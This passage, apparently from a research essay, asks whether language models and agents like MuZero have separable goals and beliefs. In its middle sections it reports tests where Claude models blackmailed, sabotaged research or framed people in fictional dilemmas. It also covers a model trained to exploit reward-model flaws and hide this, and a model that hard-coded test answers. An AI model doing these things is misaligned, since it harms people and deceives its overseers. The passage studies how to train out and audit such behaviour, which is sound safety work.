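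The researchers also tried allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal. The decoded maps then accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but allowing more positions makes any move more likely to count as correct.

Even with a perfect probe, the researchers would have to assume that the model's goal is to reach G and that its planner finds the shortest route, because they need both assumptions to calculate the best move on a decoded map. The test can then show whether a mistaken belief would explain a move, but it can't check the assumptions themselves. Suppose the model makes 100 mistakes and 58 of them fit its map. The other 42 might come from bad planning, a competing interest in keys or a faulty reading of the map, and the test can't distinguish between these causes. A model that aimed to avoid G but always chose the worst move for that aim would also pass, because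 it would move in the same way as a model that planned well to reach G.

The word "goal" in the probe's output means only the cell that the prompt marks with a G. A model told to avoid G would need the same record. A version of the lamp test proposed for the mouse could therefore be run here by changing one sentence in the prompt, without retraining. If changing the instruction from "reach G" to "avoid G" reversed the moves but left the decoded map the same, the map would be a good candidate for a belief separate from the goal. Similarly, a probe trained to detect doors could show whether the model represented a door as present when it fetched the useless key.

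Nobody has yet found a part of this map that can be edited to change the model's move. Arghal and colleagues made pairs of grids in which moving the agent or the goal changed the best move, then patched activations from one grid into the other. Patching any one of three layers never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once, at the tokens that describe the grid, did change it, but that is close to giving the model a different grid. The information seems to be spread across layers, so editing one layer leaves the original information available in others.

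### A rhyme chosen before the line

Poetry provides clearer evidence that a language model represents something it is heading for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Single neurons in such models tend to serve several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a substitute network with 30 million "features", many of which stand for a recognisable concept. They used this network to form hypotheses, which they tested by editing the original model.

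In their main example, the first line ends with "grab it" and the model's second line ends with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line leading to "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote one leading to "green". The "green" edit worked only at the line break.

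The planned word also shaped the words before it. The "rabbit" features made the model more likely to write "like", which set up a comparison with a rabbit, and suppressing them changed this step. The researchers also added the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 percent of the time.

This is a good example of separability. The researchers substituted a new planned word, and the model wrote a sensible line ending in it, using the grammar and vocabulary it already had. Within one line, the planned word acts much like the goal slot in Wentworth's proposal. But it serves a larger aim, the rhyme requested in the prompt, and the edit could override that aim. After a first line ending in "light", the model wrote a line ending in "green". Nothing restored the rhyme, whereas the Sokoban network usually returned to a good plan once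 researchers stopped interfering.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three other model families, all openly available, and more easily in larger models. But when they patched activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on that information.

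*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which a representation counts as a plan only if it causes both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. A model planning to write "accountant", for instance, should first write "an" instead of "a". Some models meet this standard in simple cases, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead when completing couplets. *What's the plan?* reports that steering can change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many models. These findings may be compatible, since a network that doesn't normally make a plan might still be able to follow one that a researcher inserts.

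### Utilities fitted to choices

A planned rhyme disappears at the end of the line, but values should last from one conversation to the next. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for lasting preferences by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. There were 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), chosen so that

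*P*(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ).

Φ converts the gap between the two utilities into a probability. If *x* has an average utility of 1 and *y* has an average of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Linear probes predicted the utilities from activations, and did so more accurately in larger models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

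Some of the utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. However, the formula treats every consistent tendency as a preference and everything else as random noise, so it cannot distinguish a preference from a systematic bias. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument shows that a bias could explain the same choices. GPT-4o may value the lives unequally, or it may have a quirk in how it answers questions of this form.

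Language models sometimes favor an option because of its position. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured how often models picked the same position after the options swapped places. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one option was plainly better, but happened in 42 percent of those where the options were equally valuable. Strong preferences are therefore more trustworthy than narrow ones. Mazeika and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging over both orders, which makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent.

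Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, raise a more serious objection. Someone who prefers a cure for a painful disease to a new park should not choose the park when the alternative is a cure for a worse disease. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose the outcome as the outcome improved. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed only 41.3 percent of comparisons, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 54.1 percent. With reasoning, the figures rose to 58.6 and 74.3 percent.

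The test is strict because one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure. Still, the results cast doubt on the idea that coherent values simply emerge as models grow. They also suggest that some of the coherence comes from the reasoning. If so, a probe applied before the reasoning starts would miss part of what determines the choice.

The preferences a model shows in its choices may have little influence on its other behavior, even when those choices are coherent. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won. Judges who didn't know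 which outcome was at stake preferred the work written for a highly valued outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

Judges preferred the version written after a plea for more effort 76.8 percent of the time, so the models could do better work. The sponsor did have some effect, since work written for a prize that would fund something harmful beat work written with no sponsor only 40.5 percent of the time. That may be a milder form of refusal, because developers train models not to help with harm. The models' fitted utilities had no effect on effort comparable to the one in the rat experiments, where animals short of salt pressed harder on the lever that had given them salt.

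*When Do LLM Preferences Predict* (2026) likewise finds that a model's preferences reliably predict the advice it gives but not how well it performs tasks. So a utility function may be a good summary of how a model compares options without being a goal that directs the rest of its behaviour.

### A direction for "better"

Gilg and colleagues read a model's utilities and also tried to edit them to change its choices. They asked Gemma-3-27B to choose which of two tasks to do, used its choices to fit utilities for thousands of tasks, and trained a linear probe on its activations to predict those utilities. The probe's weights form a direction in the activations, which they call a preference vector. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of new tasks, and it did better than a probe trained on a separate model's encoding of the same text.

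They then added the vector to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from those describing the other. The model chose the first task from about 1 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the strength and sign of the edit. Random vectors of the same size had no effect.

The vector also tracks changes in the model's preferences. When the prompt described the model as a cheese lover, the probe gave higher scores to tasks about cheese. When the model acted as the ordinary assistant, the probe scored harmless tasks higher than harmful ones, but this reversed when the prompt made the model play an evil character. Scores from a probe on the separate text encoding did not reverse, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the change.

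Adding the vector to a task is like putting a mark in the mouse's channel 55. Both edits make the network pursue the marked option, but neither changes the standard it would use to judge other options. A goal slot would have to contain that standard. The vector seems to encode the result of an evaluation, and that evaluation depends on which character is speaking.

Even "preference" may be too narrow a label. The probe was trained only on choices between tasks, but it also gave clearly different scores to true and false statements. A helpful assistant prefers to say true things, so the direction may mix what the model represents as true with what it represents as good. The researchers considered whether the direction merely tracks obedience to the character described in the prompt. They argue against this partly because steering can make the model choose tasks that its character would reject.

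Several probes at right angles to one another predicted the same preferences, so the researchers don't claim to have found the only such direction. Steering did not work in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. The probe carried over only modestly to the evil character. Its predictions correlated at 0.24 with that character's choices, compared with −0.15 for the assistant's own utilities, but a correlation of 0.24 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Probes hardly transferred at all when training, rather than a prompt, had turned Qwen into a sadist.

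### Traits as a rival to goals and beliefs

If the character determines what counts as good, researchers might do better to look for the character. *Persona vectors* describes an automated method for finding a trait's vector from only a written description of the trait, such as evil, insincere flattery or a tendency to make things up. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers subtract the average activations without the trait from the average with it, much as Mini and colleagues did to compute the mouse's cheese vector. They can use the vector to steer the model, or monitor it to see whether further training is changing the model's character. The textbook also describes work that built ten vectors, one for each end of five standard dimensions of human personality, and combined them by adding them.

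A trait such as "evil" changes how a model responds in many situations at once, including which goals it adopts and which methods it will use. Unlike cheese, it isn't a destination, and it isn't a belief about the grid either, so adding it to an agent in a grid world wouldn't determine which square the agent heads for.

It is hard to see how a decomposition would divide the trait among its parts. A model that flatters a user by accepting a wrong answer may want to please, may have come to believe the answer, or may simply have a habit of agreeing. The same vector could strengthen all three. A researcher trying to identify the model's goals would need to know which of these explains the flattery, even though reducing the flattery doesn't require it.

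Gilg and colleagues found that the two kinds of direction interact. Adding the preference vector could make Gemma's answers more evil when it was playing the evil character, but not when it was the ordinary assistant. The character could be part of the model's goal, because it determines which outcomes the model favours. But since a language model is trained to predict text, the character could equally be a belief about who is speaking, which the model uses to work out what that speaker would choose. Both interpretations predict that editing the character will change the model's preferences.

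### How far trained values carry

Training can also help test whether many of a model's behaviours depend on one value. If they do, training that changes the value in one setting should change behaviour in other settings too, whereas if each behaviour is a separate habit, only behaviour in situations similar to the training examples should change.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which the models could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of them. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

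In the most efficient training examples, which looked quite different from the test, a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. About 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The difference resembles the one between rats that had learned a turn in the plus-shaped maze and rats that had learned a place.

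Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and on stories about admirable AIs. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. They think that a model without enough relevant safety training treats the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and does what AIs in such stories usually do. In line with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

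On that explanation, the stories may have changed what the model expects an AI to do rather than what the model wants. The two may be hard to separate, even in principle, for a system that acts by continuing a character. Oddly, after the training, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, and this was still true of Claude Opus 4.5.

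Training on cases close to the test can also hide a wider problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and its rate of blackmail in the test fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work, and that their audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

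The study measured behaviour, so it can't show whether the advice changed one shared part of the network or many separate ones. Researchers could compare the network before and after such training, and see whether undoing the change in a few directions brought back both the blackmail and the other misbehaviour. They would also need to know that their tools can detect a goal, which they can check on models trained with a planted objective.

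## Systems whose correct decomposition is known in advance

Nobody knows the maze-solving mouse's true goal, so a researcher who reports finding it can't check the report. For two other kinds of system, the correct answer seems to be known in advance. Programmers have built agents out of separate modules, with a world model in one and a planner in another. Researchers have also trained known objectives into ordinary language models and asked auditors to find them.

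### The labelled boxes in MuZero

MuZero is a game-playing program from DeepMind. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, report that it matched the superhuman play of its predecessor, AlphaZero, at three board games, although only AlphaZero had the rules. The Sokoban network had to develop its own way of planning, but MuZero's designers wrote its search procedure by hand and connected it to three learned functions:

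- The *representation function* turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers.
- The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and returns its value and a policy prior, which is a first guess at the probability of each action.

Before each move, the search explores imagined futures, 800 times in board games and 50 times in Atari video games. At each point it tries the action with the highest

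*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *p*(*a* | *s*) · √*N* / (1 + *N*ₐ),

where *Q* is the average value found so far, *p* is the policy prior, *N* is the number of tries at this point, *N*ₐ is the number for this action, and *c* is about 1.25. After 100 tries, an untested action with a prior of 0.5 gets a bonus of 6.25, while one with a prior of 0.01 gets 0.125. The agent then favours the action that the search tried most often.

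In this system, the search is the planner and the value estimate represents part of the goal. The dynamics function is the transition model, but it also returns the reward, so it contains another part of the goal. An engineer who replaced only the value estimate would therefore keep part of the old goal.

Training puts more of the goal into MuZero's model. The model is run for five steps alongside a stretch of real play, and the errors in its predicted reward, value and policy are added up. No term in that sum compares the hidden state with the real state of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the model can leave out whatever doesn't help it plan.

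Suppose the mouse's maze contains a bowl of water as well as the cheese, and training rewards only the cheese. The water appears in every picture but has no effect on reward, value or policy, so a MuZero mouse can leave it out of the hidden state without penalty. If it does, and an engineer later installs a value estimate for a thirsty mouse, the search will still run, but the imagined states will contain no water. Although the two functions have separate weights, the goal has determined what the world model contains.

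### Right about value, wrong about the world

A model is value-equivalent if it gives the right values, even if its other predictions are wrong. Suppose the left passage leads to room A but the mouse's model predicts room B. If both rooms are worth 5 to the mouse, the mistake is harmless. The same mistake would mislead a mouse with a different goal, for which A was worth 5 and B only 2.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that as a model has to work for more policies and value functions, fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left. MuZero's training imposes a much weaker requirement. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that, under a modest smoothness assumption, minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises a value-equivalence error, but only for the policy that produced the training data.

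In a simpler setting, the goal's mark on the model can be written down exactly. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, study systems in which each state is a linear function of the last one and the action, plus noise, and the agent pays a cost that grows with the square of the state. Their algorithms, one of which closely resembles MuZero, learn a hidden state by predicting the total cost over the next several steps. If *x* is the best estimate of the true state and *x*ᵀ*Qx* is that total, with noise and the agent's own actions averaged out, the hidden state is approximately

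*z* = *U* *Q*^(1/2) *x*,

where *U* is an unknown rotation or reflection.

Suppose a simplified cart has position *x*₁ and speed *x*₂, and the total cost is 9*x*₁² + *x*₂². The learned hidden state is then (3*x*₁, *x*₂), apart from the rotation. If the designer cares more about speed and changes the total cost to *x*₁² + 9*x*₂², the learned state becomes (*x*₁, 3*x*₂), even though the cart's physics is the same.

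The stretching loses no information, because an analyst can undo it. Tian and colleagues assume that every part of the state eventually affects the cost. Without that assumption, some part might be multiplied by zero and lost, like the water in the maze. How much a world model leaves out therefore depends on how much of the world the goal involves. Winning at Go can depend on almost any stone, so a Go model benefits from representing most of the board.

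### Away from the agent's habits

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how well MuZero's learned model evaluates policies unlike the agent's own. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a given sequence of actions with the total those actions actually earned.

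For the agent's own policy, the model's errors were close to zero over short sequences but grew with each further step. The researchers then tested the model on every sequence of eight actions in the pole game and four in the others. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the less accurately the model evaluated it. In the pole and landing games, models saved early in training were also inaccurate when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later, which limits how much searching with such a model can improve the agent.

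To test the model on its own, He and colleagues replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities and estimated values by random play inside the model. This "free search" worked to some extent in the pole game and failed completely in the other two. Restoring the prior helped. In the pole game, they also confirmed that the prior steers the search towards sequences where the model's errors are smaller.

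MuZero's modules are therefore less independent than they appear. The search succeeds partly because the prior, which was trained on the goal, keeps it to states where the model is accurate. An engineer who changed the goal would need a new prior, which could lead the search to states where the model is unreliable.

These were small games and short sequences. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero searched as effectively as a program with a perfect model, even when it spent about 100 times longer on each move than in training. MuZero's policy prior also guided that search, so the result doesn't show that the model would support a player with a different goal.

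### Looking at the imagined boards

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) tried to see what the hidden states contain. They gave agents for five games a decoder that learns to redraw the observation from the hidden state. In familiar positions from 9 × 9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the decoder drew the stones accurately. The boards stayed clear for a few imagined moves but were blurry after 20. Illegal moves and positions from early in training were also blurry. Atari screens were worse, with blurry ghosts in Ms. Pacman and no ball in Breakout.

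The decoder was trained together with the rest of the network, so it may have pushed the hidden states to store the picture. The experiment shows that MuZero can store the board with little effect on its playing strength, but a MuZero trained without the decoder may not do so. In Breakout, the hidden state may well have recorded the missing ball in a form the decoder didn't redraw. The agent averaged 359 points, which would be hard to do without tracking the ball, and the ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error.

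In one Gomoku search, MuZero's model departed from the board in a way that suited the goal. The search doesn't stop when a game ends, and in this one White completed five in a row on a simulated move after Black had already won. The value estimate still favoured Black. Over 500 games, such estimates stayed accurate for about ten simulated moves past the end. The hidden state apparently carried the result of the game forward, along with whatever it held about the stones.

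Guei and colleagues also explain how MuZero plays well with an inaccurate model. In Go, the value estimates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averaging them along a line of play cancels much of the error. Averaging has limits, since performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

### A model that must redraw the world

DreamerV3, another agent with a built-in world model, is trained on a different objective. *StarWM* (2026) explains that its model learns to reconstruct observations while predicting forward, and that the agent then learns its policy from trajectories the model imagines. Training would push a Dreamer mouse's model to record the water because the water is in the picture. An engineer could then train a policy for a thirsty mouse inside the same model.

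*TaskSense* (2026) criticises this approach because reconstruction rewards the model for preserving everything in an observation, while decisions usually depend on a small part of it. The extra detail could be useful to someone who wants to change the task. But reconstruction removes only one of the goal's influences on the model. An agent that gathers its own experience mostly sees what its goal leads it to, so a mouse that chases cheese will have few images of rooms that never contain any.

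*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that we can't use the same probe to judge a hidden state meant for forecasting and one meant for decisions. If a probe finds no representation of water in a MuZero mouse, the model may still be working as its designers intended. A fairer test of separability would freeze each agent's world model, introduce a new reward, retrain everything else, and compare the resulting agents with ones trained on the new reward from the start.

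### An objective planted in a language model

Language models have no built-in component for the goal, but researchers can control what a model learns and in what order. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used this control to plant an objective in a model. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. The team wrote fictional documents describing 52 flaws in these reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate or to answers that end with film recommendations.

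The researchers first trained a language model on the documents, then trained it to exploit all but five of the flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. The first stage gave the model beliefs about what reward models rate highly, and the second rewarded it for acting on most of those beliefs. The researchers could then use the remaining five flaws to test whether the model had learned separate habits or a general aim of scoring well with reward models.

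The model exploited those five too. So did a copy that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built from the open model Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The copy generalised better when the researchers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers than when they gave it only good answers to imitate.

This is good evidence that the behaviours are connected, but the connection need not be a goal of getting high scores. Like the stories about admirable AIs, the documents may have changed the model's predictions about how an AI behaves, rather than the model's own goals.

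Four teams then investigated Marks and colleagues' model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. The successful methods included searching the training data and using a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into features like the ones for "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. An automated investigator described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* later found the objective in 13 percent of runs, or 42 percent when it pooled findings from several runs.

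In the Llama copy, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues examined the 20 features most active at the marker that opens the model's turn. One of them was active wherever the model exploited a flaw, whether by quoting a country's population in brackets or by urging the user to vote. It was also active on the documents that described the flaws, so the network had evidently linked those descriptions to its own behavior.

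The evidence is too weak to call this feature the goal. In the original Llama, it responds mainly to technical writing, including chemistry. In the copy, it is also active when the model is only reading about the flaws, so a label like "one of those flaws" fits at least as well as "exploit this". The researchers don't report editing the feature, so its causal role is unknown. The case for a separable goal would be much stronger if suppressing the feature stopped the copy from exploiting the flaws but left it able to describe them. The researchers were also unsure whether finding the feature would have helped an auditor.

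### Auditors find topics and infer aims

A larger test the next year supports the same conclusion. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and gave an AI investigator 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. One model was selectively sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator identified this behaviour in one of 16 attempts by conversation alone, and in eight of 16 when it could also see sparse autoencoder features.

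The features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments. They gave the investigator a topic, and it discovered the model's attitude by asking questions about AI policy. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. Its features pointed to programming competitions, and the investigator asked generic coding questions and usually missed the cheating. The investigator did not read an aim from the activations in either case.

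In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used a more exact answer key. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten facts. Each copy followed a random rule based on one to four of those facts. An investigator saw ten of a copy's decisions, plus the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict others.

For copies that had learned to give only a decision and no explanation, the investigator was right 75.0 percent of the time without a tool and 79.7 percent with the best tool, relevance patching. Relevance patching estimates how much each fact contributes to the decision by using gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in the input. Sparse autoencoders and several other tools gave no reliable benefit.

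To find out why, Zhong and colleagues examined the score each tool gave to each fact. Whether a fact was in the rule accounted for about 56 percent of the variation in relevance patching's scores. It accounted for about 2 percent of the variation for the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words, whereas which fact was being scored accounted for 47 percent. The logit lens could show that the network represented a car's colour, but it gave little indication of whether colour affected the decision. Relevance patching does better, but it identifies which inputs matter without locating a part of the network that holds the rule.

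### One label, several mechanisms

If a planted behaviour always produced the same internal structure, its name would be a reasonable guide to what auditors should find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *The Model Organism Lottery*, using three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in discussions of the military. They planted each quirk using up to seven training methods and adjusted the training so that all versions showed the quirk about equally often.

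The versions differed greatly in how easily tools could detect the quirk. An investigator using an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, found the right quirk 41.1 percent of the time on the directly trained models. The researchers also made copies by training a different base model on the first models' answers. The investigator found the right quirk in these only 16.3 percent of the time, although each copy showed it about as often as the model it copied. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

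There are at least two other explanations. The networks may produce the same behaviour by different mechanisms, or share a mechanism that is harder to read in some of them. The tests also used prompts unrelated to the quirk. A network that stores an interest in submarines in its weights, and activates it only when someone mentions the military, would show no sign of it on a question about gardening.

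In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the *Pando* models to follow the same rules using a gentler method. The original versions had lost some of their general ability, and scored only 85.7 percent as well as the base model on a test of conversation. Retraining restored much of this ability. The more of it a model regained, the more the logit lens tended to improve at helping an investigator recover the model's rule. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the logit lens's poor result was partly due to how Zhong and colleagues had trained their models.

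### What the designer knows

The designer of a planted objective knows every training example and can test the finished model's behaviour. These checks can reveal that an auditor has reported the wrong behaviour, or that a tool has highlighted facts the model doesn't use. They can't establish that a tool has missed a separate goal, because the network may not contain one. Zhong and colleagues are careful not to claim that their networks contain decision trees. A rule such as "buy the car if it is red and less than five years old" gives the same decisions whether a network checks the colour first, the age first or both at once.

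The names designers give to planted behaviours need the same care. Szablewski and colleagues call their Italian-food quirk a preference, but a model that keeps suggesting Italian food might instead have learned that users like it. Wang and colleagues also trained medical models with demographic biases, such as choosing more aggressive treatment for young patients. Such a model may believe that young patients tolerate the treatment better, place more value on their recovery, or simply associate the word "young" with a particular answer. Any of the three would produce the answer that training rewarded.

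To narrow this down, a researcher could add to the question that this young patient tolerates strong treatment badly. The model should change its answer if it relies on the belief, but not if it uses the shortcut. Unlike the label, the result would be evidence about the finished network.

MuZero's labels are more informative because they describe how its parts are connected. The programmers know which output the search is meant to maximise, so they know which function is the value function and which is the dynamics function. But they chose these connections before training, and what information passes through them depends on training. To calibrate a tool for finding separable goals, a researcher needs a network in which edits have already shown that the goal can change while the rest keeps working.

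## Whether a network has only one correct interpretation

Two different explanations of a network may both pass every test. Nobody can rule this out for a network with millions of weights, because there are too many possible explanations to list. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, therefore studied networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They borrow a term from statistics and call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the agreed standard.

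### When does a network follow an algorithm?

Their main example is the logical function XOR, which works like a staircase light that is on when exactly one of its two switches is up. One algorithm checks whether at least one switch is up and whether at least one is down, and turns the light on if both are true. Another checks whether only the first switch is up and whether only the second is up, and turns the light on if either is true. The two algorithms always give the same result, so you can't tell which one a network uses from its output alone.

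Causal abstraction can test this using a network's internal activations. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if a map links its variables to the network's activations so that changing a variable has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations.

Suppose both switches are up. The first algorithm's two answers are yes and no, so the light is off. A researcher replaces the second answer with the one from a run in which both switches are down, which is yes. Both answers are now yes, so the algorithm turns the light on, although neither switch has moved. The researcher then makes the same swap in the network by patching the activations that supposedly hold the second answer. If the network also turns the light on, it has passed this part of the test.

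Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Four switch settings give 16 ordered pairs of runs to swap between, so a network that agreed with the algorithm on 12 of them would score 75 percent.

### Forty-five thousand accounts of six hidden neurons

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, and searched for explanations in two ways. First, they looked for circuits, which are subsets of the neurons and connections that can do the whole task alone, and for ways to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 consistent labellings each, 45,543 in all. Second, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its variables. They tried only two algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly,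 in a total of 159 different ways.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match to an algorithm.

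Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. A network with more than 100,000 weights that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones also had multiple explanations. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

One small circuit, which Méloux and colleagues describe in full, shows where the extra explanations come from. Each of the two neurons in its second hidden layer has three levels of activation: one for both switches up, one for both down, and one for exactly one up. A logical label allows only yes and no, so the analyst has to choose where to divide the three levels. Different choices lead to different accounts:

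| | Left neuron means | Right neuron means | How the output is produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | The switches match | At least one switch is down | By reversing the left neuron |
| Another account | Both switches are up | Exactly one switch is up | By copying the right neuron |

The two accounts differ on which neuron computes the answer. Both fit the activations because the network has three levels and the analyst chose where to divide them.

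Other differences between labellings matter less. For example, some labellings differ only in what a neuron would do if the first hidden layer held a combination of values that no switch setting produces. If labels that agree for every switch setting count as the same, the circuit has six labellings instead of 24.

### A map that does the work itself

In larger networks, a variable may be spread across many neurons. Researchers therefore convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates between runs, and convert the result back. The conversion is usually linear, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of neuron activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

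Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be as complex as one likes, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
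- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem holds because the map itself can carry out the algorithm's computation. Each input produces a distinct pattern of activations, so the map can convert that pattern into the value the algorithm would have computed and store it in a coordinate. After a swap, the map can produce a pattern of activations that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce every output.

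Sutter and colleagues went beyond the theorem by testing networks that couldn't do the task. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Each model read a sentence that introduced two people, then had to complete a second sentence, in which one person gave something to the other, with the recipient's name. The algorithm's inner variable recorded the order of the names. With a complex map, untrained models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly. An untrained model has random weights and no method for finding the recipient, so the map must have supplied the method.

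The same thing happened with a small network whose task was to classify whether two pairs of items had the same relation, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With the most complex map, the untrained network scored over 80 percent. With linear maps, the relevant variables had seemed easier to find in the early layers than in the third, but this pattern disappeared with non-linear maps.

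### Edits that use an idle route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that even a linear map can mislead. Their example is a network with three hidden neurons, which hold *x*, 0 and *x* for an input *x*. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so the network copies its input. The first neuron is not connected to the output, and the second is connected but always zero, so only the third carries the signal.

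Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, which gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1), and wants it to behave as if the input were 5. Patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But the researcher could also patch along the direction halfway between the first two neurons. Their sum is 1 when the input is 1 and 5 when the input is 5, so the patch adds 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

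This second patch reads from a neuron that does not affect the output and writes to one that is normally idle. It controls the network perfectly, but the network never uses that route without the patch. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

They found a similar case in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using sentences like those about gifts. They used an optimiser to find a direction that controlled which name the model chose. They did this first in an internal layer that earlier research had found to matter little for this task, and then in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A figure above 100 percent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

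| What the researchers patched | Internal layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

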